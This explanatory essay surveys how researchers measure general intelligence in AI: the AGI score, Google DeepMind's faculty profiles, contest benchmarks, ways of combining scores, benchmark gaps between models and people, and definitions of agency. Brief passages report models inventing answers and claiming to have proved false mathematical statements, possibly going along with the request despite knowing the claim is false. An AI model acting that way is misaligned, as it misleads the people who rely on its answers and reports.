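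The scoring is also coarse. Khoja and Hiscott say GPT-5 made up answers to a little over 30% of the questions on one difficult test, but it got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts, the same score a model would get for making up every answer. Different graders may also reach different totals, because the framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions and anyone can grade a system by hand.

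A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not an average graduate. It isn't clear how many people would qualify.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release. A newer model would probably score higher, at least on reasoning. The framework includes ARC puzzles as a test of reasoning, and GPT-6.2 now solves more of them than the average person.

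In October 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to fill every gap except memory storage, which they thought would require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, but smaller than the one that produced LLMs.

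### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues published a different list for Google DeepMind. They argued that earlier efforts did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on psychological testing. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
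- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- *metacognition*, which means knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking
- *executive functions*, such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The two lists weight some abilities very differently. Social cognition is one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, while understanding what other people know or believe is worth two points out of 100 in the AGI score. Speed is worth ten points in the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off the DeepMind list because it depends partly on hardware, and they recommend measuring it on every task instead.

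The proposed evaluation has three steps. Evaluators first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The developers have never seen the questions, and an independent party checks the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. The ten percentages are the system's *cognitive profile*.

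Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and have not published a profile of a real one. One of the three beats the median person in every faculty. That may sound like an ordinary level of ability, but few people would reach it. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each person's score in faculty $i$ can then take the form

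$$X_i = Z_i - Z_0$$

where $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_{10}$ are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, and zero is the median score. The shared $Z_0$ produces the correlation. A person is above the median in all ten faculties only if $Z_0$ is the smallest of the eleven draws, which has a probability of 1/11. With no correlation at all, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. A system can therefore fall below the median in some faculty and still be no more uneven than most people.

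The two groups also disagree about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a model has the underlying ability. They use the term "capability contortions" for using one strength to hide a weakness, as when a model rereads a huge context window because it can't store memories. Burnell and colleagues ask only what the system can do, and would measure how well it keeps track of information over time by any method. A model that keeps good notes could therefore do well on Google DeepMind's memory tests and still deserve a zero for memory storage from Hendrycks and colleagues.

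Google DeepMind's approach fits better with Millière and Rathkopf's warning against requiring machines to work as people do. But the objection to workarounds is also practical, because a substitute may fail on longer tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect long context windows to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. An evaluator can test this prediction with longer tasks without first settling what counts as real memory.

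### What the contest produced

Half of the abilities on the list lacked good tests, so Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle ran a contest from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Entrants designed tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced the contest, which offered $200,000 in prizes.

One winner in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by co-designer zxsimon, explains how they work. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then that it had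 to finish what it had started, and kept building.

In the battle games, the player must discover which creatures beat which. Qwen3-30B, also a small model, found the best match on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13, when the game reversed the rules. All five people who tried the battle games found them easy, but five testers are far from a representative sample. zxsimon also doubts that success in such games predicts success at real work.

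Another entrant, Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asked models to schedule employees' shifts. A conventional program can calculate the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 rather than a pass or a fail. The models averaged 81.5 on small schedules and 28.6 on large ones. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. The decline shows a limit to the models' planning, but Lothian gives no human scores, so we can't tell whether they plan worse than people. The largest schedules, with 3,360 slots to fill, would also be too much for most people working by hand.

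*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 items on learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive functions, and adds questions about a model's monitoring of its own answers. The contest also led to the battery's sixth task, which tests whether a model adjusts its choices in advance based on stated rewards and penalties.

These entries help with the first of Google DeepMind's three steps. The profiles still need the large human sample, which is slower and more expensive to collect than a model's answers.

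### Averages and weakest links

Even with perfect tests, combining the results can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth averages 90%, but fails every task that needs the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example with memory storage as the missing domain, and warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia.

How much the gap matters depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. Suppose each task needs $k$ of the ten abilities, chosen at random. The system succeeds whenever the missing ability is not among them, so its success rate is

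$$1 - \frac{k}{10}$$

A system that has nine of ten abilities and completely lacks the tenth succeeds 90% of the time if each task needs one ability picked at random, which matches its average score. If each task needs three abilities, it succeeds 70% of the time, and if each needs all ten, it never succeeds. Simple averaging therefore treats abilities as if people used them one at a time, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that complex tasks rarely use just one ability.

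The opposite approach is to score a system by its weakest domain. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes both:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average at $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score as $p$ falls without limit.

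| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 in nine, 10 in one | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 100 in nine, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum does not reflect any progress outside the weakest domain, so Fourati averages the results for every $p$ from $-1$ to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58% in the figures Fourati used.

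GPT-5's overall score of 24% depends partly on how the calculation handles zeros. Its zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with one thousandth would raise the geometric mean to about 31% and the overall score to about 29%. The choice between these values is arbitrary, because nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell them apart.

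Fourati also points out that GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 measures something different, and models can improve at its puzzles without storing any lasting memories.

A more serious problem with requiring a minimum in every domain is that many people would fail. A person blind from birth would score zero for visual processing and lose the four points for visual working memory. Their AGI score could be at most 86, and the minimum rule would reduce it to zero. Fourati writes that an AI which fails completely in perception cannot count as general. If lacking vision alone counts as such a failure, the same standard would deny general intelligence to blind people, who plainly have it.

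Other senses can make up for much of the loss of sight, but the loss of the ability to form memories is far harder to overcome, as Molaison's life showed. A sensible minimum score would therefore apply only to abilities that nothing else can replace, and researchers would have to find out which those are. Burnell and colleagues say the link between particular faculties and real-world performance still needs empirical study. Until that is done, the full profile of scores is more informative than any total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing it alongside their score.

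### Does a list made for people fit a machine?

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. If everyone gets full marks on a test, the scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything and the test drops out of the analysis. A list based only on this method would miss abilities that all healthy adults have, such as knowing that a cup is still there when a newspaper covers it. It is especially risky for designers to assume that a machine has these abilities.

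Both groups partly correct for this. Hendrycks and colleagues added questions that would be pointless in an adult IQ test, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Burnell and colleagues include detecting edges in a picture, dividing a stream of sound into words, and noticing when something nearby changes. Psychologists learned about many such abilities from experiments or from patients who had lost them. Still, nobody can be sure the lists are complete, because psychologists may never have noticed an ability that never fails in people.

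Tests made for people also rely on assumptions about who is taking them. The essay in The Yale Review gives the example of the bar exam, whose designers could assume that no candidate had memorised large parts of the internet. A person's pass is evidence of other skills that a lawyer needs, but a model may pass without them, so its score may be poor evidence of how it would handle a client.

Machines also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distance with lasers and generating images directly. They also note that models take in text as tokens, without seeing or hearing it. This means a model doesn't have to recognise letters on a page, but it may also explain why models have had trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

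The AGI score is meant to represent human-level ability, yet it gives three points for generating images and short videos, such as a clip of somebody typing. A well-educated adult might sketch the scene, but no human can produce the video without a camera or software.

The lists also differ on whether to include physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and moving parts, though they include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer. People with paralysis can think as well as anyone, which supports leaving out strength and dexterity. But Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror because his brain had learned, and a list without motor skills misses that kind of learning.

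Burnell and colleagues include controlling a body or a robot under generation, and learning through practice under learning. They note that touch, smell and a sense of temperature would be useful for cooking and manufacturing, but leave the details for a later version. A system could reach 100 on the AGI score and still be unable to make a sandwich, a task that Todd lists among those frontier models can't do.

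## Where models score below people on separate abilities

Almost any low score could be due to a missing ability, a poor input channel, or a lack of training for the task. If a model gives the wrong total for a scanned invoice, it may be unable to add, or it may add well but have mistaken a smudged 3 for an 8. It may also read and add well but fail because it wasn't trained on invoices that take off the discount after tax.

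Experiments can separate these causes. If the model gets the total right when someone types in the figures, the scan caused the error. If a few hundred practice invoices fix the problem, even on layouts the model has never seen, the model lacked training. If it still fails with clean input and plenty of practice, the ability is probably missing. It also helps to check that the invoice has a correct total, because some test questions are faulty.

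### Seeing

A language model that accepts pictures uses a *vision encoder*, a network that converts a picture into lists of numbers. The model then processes these numbers along with the tokens of the question. The conversion can lose detail, and the model can also reason badly about the detail that remains.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 388 questions that need eyesight and very little language. Some ask which bin a tangled line leads to, and others ask which of several near-identical drawings is the odd one out. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test. The later model scores in the table come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which published them in August 2026, and from NVIDIA's page on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

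| Who took the test | Score | Score with a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7% |

Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school and the test was short, so the age comparisons are rough.

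Most of that gap has closed. The best model was 44 points behind the adults in January. By August, Qwen3.8 was 28 points behind on its own and less than 9 behind with a code tool, which lets a model write small programs for tasks such as enlarging or measuring part of a picture.

The weights are the same with and without the tool, so training can't explain the 20-point difference between the two scores. The difference suggests that much of the remaining trouble is in extracting detail from the picture. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a program can also solve a maze outright, and then the tool has replaced the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a contortion. However, people aren't marked down for tracing a maze with a finger.

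Training seems to explain the rise from 28.9% to 65.7%, since the two Qwen models are the same size. The most likely explanation for most of the jump is practice on puzzles like BabyVision's, because if Alibaba had improved the model's vision in general, its other vision scores should have risen too, and they mostly rose by only a few points. The model went from 62.5% to 65.5% on ERQA, which Qwen lists under embodied intelligence, and from 84.1% to 85.9% on RealWorldQA, a test of real-world perception. Computer use, which also depends on seeing the screen, improved by 20 points, but it gets a great deal of training of its own. If practice does explain most of the jump, the low scores in January did not reflect a fixed limit of the design, but the high scores in August may be a poor guide to how well the model sees anything else.

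A small experiment by Chen and colleagues had looked less promising. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on 1,400 similar puzzles, and its BabyVision score rose only from 13.1% to 17.9%. The model got much better at choosing the piece that completes a flat pattern (23% to 45%) but slightly worse at following lines and paths.

They attribute this to a *verbalization bottleneck*. In their view, models turn what they see into something like a description before reasoning about it, and the description loses details such as the exact curve of a line. When Gemini traced tangled lines, for instance, it wrote itself directions ("curves down", "continues along the bottom") and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. Reinforcement learning encourages longer written reasoning, which doesn't help if the errors come from putting the image into words.

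Chen and colleagues tested three models that answer by drawing on the picture, which should do better if reasoning in text were the only problem. On an adapted version of the test, the best scored 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes. The two versions aren't directly comparable, and image generators may have weaknesses of their own. Still, Qwen3.8 reasons in text and more than doubled its predecessor's score without tools, so reasoning in text is at least less limiting than it looked in January.

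### Space and physics

Gemini's shortfall on BabyVision's spatial questions varied by task. Adults scored 100% on counting the blocks in a drawing of a stack, some of them hidden, while Gemini scored 20.5%. On imagining how a folded and cut sheet of paper will look when opened, adults scored 96% and Gemini 50%. Gemini came closer on choosing how an object looks from another side (67%, against 94% for adults), perhaps because simple rules about rows and columns are enough to answer many of those questions. Adults scored only 78% on matching a cube to its unfolded surface. The August scores are totals, so they can't be used to tell whether block counting improved as much as the other tasks.

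*Visual Cognition in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, January 2025) is the study that researchers usually cite on intuitive physics. According to the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's essay *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the models could name the colours of the blocks in a picture but had trouble matching people's judgements of whether the stack would stay up. They also fell short on causal reasoning and on intuitive psychology, the everyday understanding of what others want and believe.

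Naming the colours shows that a model took in at least some of the picture, but perhaps not enough to judge a tower's stability, which may depend on a block sticking out by a few pixels. The study's standard is also unusual because it compares models with people, who sometimes misjudge towers. Tenenbaum notes that people see some stable stacks as unstable, so a model with a better grasp of physics than ours could score lower for judging them correctly.

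Tenenbaum proposes that people run a rough simulation in their heads, somewhat like the physics engine of a video game. A program that rebuilds the scene in three dimensions and simulates the next few moments predicts human judgements closely, with no training on towers. It does almost as well on an unfamiliar question, such as whether more red or more yellow blocks will fall if someone bumps the table.

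In a later experiment, he and his colleagues replaced the picture of the table with a description in words ("a tall stack of red blocks") and had a language model translate it into code for a simulator. The combination predicted people's answers almost as well as the simulator had from pictures. So even a small language model could interpret the description well enough to set up the simulation. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could do the simulating itself, because the simulator always did it.

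The models in the 2025 study are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about the models of December 2026. On BabyVision, for example, most of a 44-point gap closed within eight months.

### Full marks on the AIME, under 75% on a children's contest

Tenenbaum reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, one of the hardest mathematics contests for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He doesn't name the children's contest, but the description fits the Mathematical Kangaroo, which is the largest mathematics contest in the world and sets separate papers for different ages.

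The AIME is almost entirely text, whereas many Kangaroo questions for younger children depend on a picture. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, uses the AIME to test reasoning about text problems and the Kangaroo to test visual reasoning. MathArena gives the model each Kangaroo question as a single image that includes the question's text.

Addepto's *Can an LLM get an IQ score*, a company blog post, separates the two kinds of question. GPT-5 got 95.2% of the Kangaroo questions without pictures right, but only 66.1% of those with pictures. If a share $q$ of the questions on a paper have pictures, a model with these success rates should score

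$$95.2(1 - q) + 66.1q = 95.2 - 29.1q$$

per cent. With no pictures it scores 95%, and the score drops to 75% when about 69% of the questions have them. GPT-5.2 is a different model, so this is only an illustration, but pictures alone could produce a contrast of the size that Tenenbaum describes. GPT-5's average also fell from about 130 points out of 150 on the papers for grades 11 and 12 to 100 on those for grades 5 and 6.

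Pictures came to account for most of the remaining errors only once models had nearly mastered the text questions. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested older models, including GPT-4o, on Kangaroo-style questions. Most did better when a question had no image, but often not by much, because they were mediocre at the text questions too. Some of their scores on pictures were still very low. According to the forum post *A visual task that's hard for GPT-4o*, GPT-4o scored 12% on a visual task based on a question for grades 3 and 4, where guessing would give 4%.

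Questions with pictures may also call for a different kind of thinking, so difficulty reading images may not explain all of the difference between 95% and 66%. Addepto observes that test papers for younger children rely more on informal logic and puzzles than on algebra. The cleanest test is to put the same puzzle into words. Khoja and Hiscott reported that models scored higher when they received a visual IQ test as text, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the image input, although whoever writes the description also does some of the visual interpretation for the model.

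The contrast is less embarrassing than it sounds, because we can't tell from "under 75%" how the children did. *M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida et al., 2026) compared models with more than 68,000 students on past Kangaroo papers. One model scored above the 94th percentile on the harder levels and at the 44th on the easier ones, which contain more picture questions. Its performance was clearly uneven, but even on the easier levels it did about as well as the typical young entrant, and children who enter a mathematics contest are probably better at mathematics than most.

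Newer models have closed most of the gap. The table gives the leading scores on the 2025 Kangaroo for April, from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), and for June, from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

| Paper | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, grades 1–2 | GPT-5.5 (April) | 95.8% |
| Kangaroo, grades 3–4 | GPT-5.5 (April) | 89.6% |
| Kangaroo, grades 5–6 | GPT-5.5 (April) | 90.0% |
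| Kangaroo, grades 7–8 | Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 96.7% |
| Kangaroo, grades 11–12 | Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 100% |
| AIME 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 100% |

The paper for third and fourth graders had the lowest score of the six, though it was still high. Kangaroo papers have 24 or 30 questions. On a 24-question paper, a score under 75% means more than six wrong answers, and 89.6% means two or three.

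School mathematics shows the same trend. *Seeing Is Solving* gave six models 376 questions that can't be solved without the figure, and the best model got about 55% right. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports about 88% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be the same set. The number of questions never solved fell from 31 to 17, and some of those 17 were faulty, with problems such as an image the model couldn't open or missing information. As scores approach 100%, such faults account for more of the apparent gap between models and people.

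Models are now well ahead of people on some work that takes years of training. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compared an AI system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system received the cases as text and did not have to examine a patient. In mathematics, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs, and 74% on questions drawn from new research papers.

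### Understanding other people

In its contest, Google DeepMind sought better tests of the remaining mental abilities, among others, and comparisons between current models and people on these abilities are correspondingly limited.

In one of the more informative studies, Tenenbaum and his colleagues told people the results of a few imaginary team contests, such as canoe races, and asked how strong a certain player was or how hard that player had tried. For example, if Val and Gale lose to Sam and Kay, but Val and Harper then beat Sam and Ness, Sam may be weaker than the first race suggested, or may have eased off in the second. Other participants made up complications, such as Kay having hardly slept or Ness having just had an energy drink.

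People's answers to such questions are fairly consistent. A language model that reasoned only in words matched them less well than a system in which a language model first wrote a small program relating strength, effort and results, and the program then calculated the probabilities. The team that built the second system made the comparison, which again measured agreement with people.

The model seems to have lacked a way to keep all the results and complications consistent with one another while it reached an answer. Poor visual perception can't explain its performance, because the task had no pictures. Missing knowledge can't either, because a language model supplied the idea that a tired athlete paddles badly. A person might also do badly on the same problem without pencil and paper.

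### Knowing what one knows

Metacognition includes knowing how likely an answer is to be correct, which is a separate ability from answering correctly. Two clerks might each process 70 out of 100 invoices correctly. If one flags the remaining 30 as doubtful and the other hands over all 100 with the same confidence, only the first can safely work unsupervised.

A MathArena test scores models on whether they reject false claims in research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* finds that models often claim to have proved such statements. Models are improving quickly, though. According to The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on the claims from March 2026 and 38.7% on those from February, while its successor GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% and 69.8%.

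That is a large gain within one generation, but the platform lists no score for mathematicians, so it doesn't show how models compare with people. The scores also mix two kinds of failure. A model may produce a bogus proof because it can't tell that the claim is false, which is a gap in its mathematics, or it may be able to tell and go along with the request anyway. To distinguish the two, a researcher could ask whether the claim is true in one session and ask for a proof in another. A model that answers "false" in the first session and supplies a proof in the second knows the claim is false but doesn't use that knowledge when asked for a proof.

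A simpler test is to leave out a question's figure. A student told to find an angle in a missing diagram will say that the diagram is missing, and *Seeing Is Solving* argues that an AI tutor should do the same. GPT-5.5 got almost none of the school questions right without their figures, as it should. That score doesn't show whether its responses requested the figure or used an invented angle, which matters more for a tutor than the score itself.

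### Attention and executive functions

BabyVision's search puzzles come close to testing attention, because the solver has to check many similar drawings without skipping any. Adults scored 87.5% at finding the odd one out, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 56% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. Adults scored 80% at finding two identical drawings, compared with 15% for Gemini and 26.5% for the best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.8. A model could fail these puzzles because it searches carelessly or because it can't see the differences, and enlarging the drawings would help only with the second problem. Attention is easier to isolate in text. The detail about five small kiwis that misled models in Apple's experiment was legible, so the models failed in how they used it.

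Board games call for planning, one of the executive functions. Tenenbaum points out that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, matched the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. Sixteen months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on a chess test for language models with a rating of 1,511, while GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting had 1,087. In the usual rating formula, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

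$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(1511 - 1087)/400}} \approx 0.92$$

so Gemini would take about 92% of the points in a match between the two. The rating doesn't place either of them among human players unless the opponents came from a pool in which people also have ratings. Chess is also one of the most written-about games in the world, and a model may have picked up good moves from its training text without being much of a planner.

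Invented games, such as those in Turn Bench, avoid that problem. The small models tested on them kept following plans that had stopped making sense, the kind of failure clinicians look for when they test patients' executive function. But results from small models are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Physical skill

People still have a wide and obvious lead in physical skill. Dwarkesh Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. AI systems have had millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't carry out complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines.

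This comparison is unusually good for telling whether a robot's hardware or its controller is at fault, because only the controller changes. If a person can fold laundry through a robot's cameras and grippers, that equipment is good enough for the task, and a model that fails at it lacks the skill to control the hardware. The argument covers only tasks that remote operators can do. The hardware could still be at fault when a robot fails at a job that needs a delicate sense of touch.

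Part of the difficulty is timing. By the time a robot has processed the image of a rolling cup, the cup has moved. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) explain that the human motor system makes up for its own delays by predicting what is about to happen. It also has many layers, from spinal circuits that respond within milliseconds to the cortex, which plans far ahead. They suggest that robots would be more flexible with layers of this kind. A language model that writes out its reasoning before every movement would be much too slow to catch the cup, though it might do well at deciding which cup to fetch.

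Patel estimates that self-driving cars have had 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager with 20 hours at the wheel, even if all of the teenager's first 16 years count as practice. At 16 waking hours a day, those years come to about 93,000 hours. The cars' data would then amount to 93 million to 930 million hours, or roughly 5 to 47 billion kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. These totals are only what his estimate implies, since he gives no figures for the companies' data.

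The ratio depends heavily on what counts as practice. Counting only the 20 hours at the wheel makes it almost 5,000 times larger, in the millions. That overstates the gap between cars and people, because a 16-year-old already knows that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. Counting every waking hour understates the gap, since most of a childhood has nothing to do with traffic.

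The two learners also need different levels of skill. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a beginner, and new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. A company running thousands of driverless cars needs them to drive much better than that, including in rare dangers that take a great many kilometres to encounter. Reaching only the teenager's level of skill would have taken less data, so the ratio would be smaller.

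## Agency: what it means to have and pursue goals

A driverless car controls its speed, lane and braking, but a passenger chooses the destination. Many computer scientists would call the car an agent because it acts to reach a goal, while many philosophers would hesitate because the goal is the passenger's. Disagreements about whether LLMs have agency often arise because people use the word in these different ways.

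### Four definitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, one of the least demanding, is that a system has goals if assuming it does is the best way to predict its behaviour. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to ask which move would help it win. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, mention a measure based on this idea, which scores a system by how well a supposed set of goals predicts what it does.

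The definition of agency used so far is stricter, because it requires a system to choose actions for their expected effects. This rules out habits, which respond little to the value of the result, as Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Experimenters can test whether a mouse that has learned to press a lever for sugar water is pursuing the sugar or acting from habit. They let the mouse drink as much sugar water as it likes, then give it the lever again. If it presses less than before, it was pressing for the sugar, and if it presses as often, it was probably acting from habit.

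*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and act by its own norms. A Parkinson's tremor fails the third condition because the movement starts in the person but serves no aim. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but it fails the second condition because the mother does the acting. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs itself, moves itself, and may starve if it goes the wrong way, so success and failure matter to it even without an observer.

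Under the most demanding definition, an agent must act on reasons it endorses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) associates this view with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and illustrates it with eating. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why she eats when she is stressed, decide that anxiety is a bad reason to eat, and make herself a rule about dinner.

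| System | Goals best predict its behaviour | Chooses actions for their effects | Maintains itself by its own norms | Acts on reasons it endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the game | No | No |
| Mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| LLM answering one question | Mostly | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| LLM agent on a week-long project | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

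Saying that a thermostat has a goal adds almost nothing to an explanation of its behavior, because the rule "switch on below 20 degrees" predicts everything it does. A chess program does choose moves by their expected effects, since it compares the positions they would lead to, but nothing happens to it if it loses.

An LLM answering one question is harder to classify as an agent, since it acts once and doesn't observe the effect of its answer. Still, studies that Arghal and colleagues cite found that models can choose later words before writing the ones that lead up to them, which is a small case of choosing means to an end. An LLM agent on a week-long project is a clearer case because it runs a test, reads the error message and changes its plan. This fits the definition in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook, in which an agent acts, observes the effect and adapts. But the LLM agent doesn't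 maintain itself. People pay for its electricity, and its weights stay the same if the project fails.

The last two definitions are stricter in different ways, so a system can meet a "stronger" one and fail a "weaker" one. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and colleagues' definition but probably doesn't compare expected effects, while a chess program compares expected effects but doesn't meet their definition. The philosopher Jeff Sebo therefore suggests asking about the particular capacity that matters instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents, according to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium held in May.

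### Autonomy, capability, persistence and consciousness

Autonomy usually means working without supervision. An industrial robot arm that welds car doors all night in an empty building is autonomous in this sense, but it has no agency because it repeats programmed movements and chooses nothing. A clerk whose manager checks every invoice has little autonomy but plenty of agency. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a different definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. They hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a chess program that plays unsupervised from its programmers' book of openings isn't very autonomous.

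Capability is also separate from agency, although people often infer a lack of agency from a bad result. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, argues that LLMs lack agency, and describes an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. When an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claude assumed that others would want one too and spent its money on a stock of cubes that didn't sell. Claude bought them in pursuit of a goal and because of the effect it expected, so the example is better evidence of weak judgement than of missing agency.

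Persistence can occur without a goal. Everitt and colleagues saw some weaker models keep repeating the same measurement because they were stuck in a loop of repeated text. An agent with a goal can also persist when it should stop and ask.

Some philosophers think that only a conscious being, one that has experiences, can be an agent. If they are right, tests of behaviour can't show that an LLM is an agent, because a system might act exactly like a person and experience nothing. The AI researcher Tegan Maharaj argued at the symposium that consciousness isn't necessary for the forms of agency that matter for safety and regulation. Researchers can observe whether a system plans ahead and adapts its behaviour, but they have no widely accepted way to define consciousness in technical terms.

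### Degrees of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions of agency rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with physical surroundings counting for more than simulated ones. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing and ordering many subgoals. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

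| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but has a modest agency profile, because it can't affect anything outside the game. A system's profile also depends on its setting. A model that can only recommend a payment has less efficacy than the same model with access to the company's bank account, even though its abilities haven't changed. Efficacy is the least useful of the four dimensions for comparing minds, because it depends so much on what people allow a system to do.

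Goal complexity is closer to a mental ability, and people acquire it slowly. According to Mumford, children of about five can look forward to events and make simple plans, but plans with sub-plans and alternatives develop fully only in adolescence. One possible measure of goal complexity is how long the same task takes a person, which is also the idea behind time horizons.

None of the four systems reaches level 5 for goal complexity, which requires a system both to interpret vague objectives and to generate its own goals. These abilities are quite different. An agent that is told to "sort out our late payments" and works out what to do has interpreted a vague objective, whereas a clerk who notices the late payments and decides to look into them without being asked has generated a goal. A system could rate highly on every dimension without ever generating a goal of its own.

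### Can a borrowed goal be one's own?

The best-known argument that LLMs lack agency is that an agent must have goals of its own, and an LLM has none because its goals come from its training and its prompt. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a researcher at McGill University, defended a version of this argument at the symposium. Facal reports that he accepted that AI agents interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but held that agency in the philosophical sense also requires pursuing one's own goals, and that people assign AI agents their goals.

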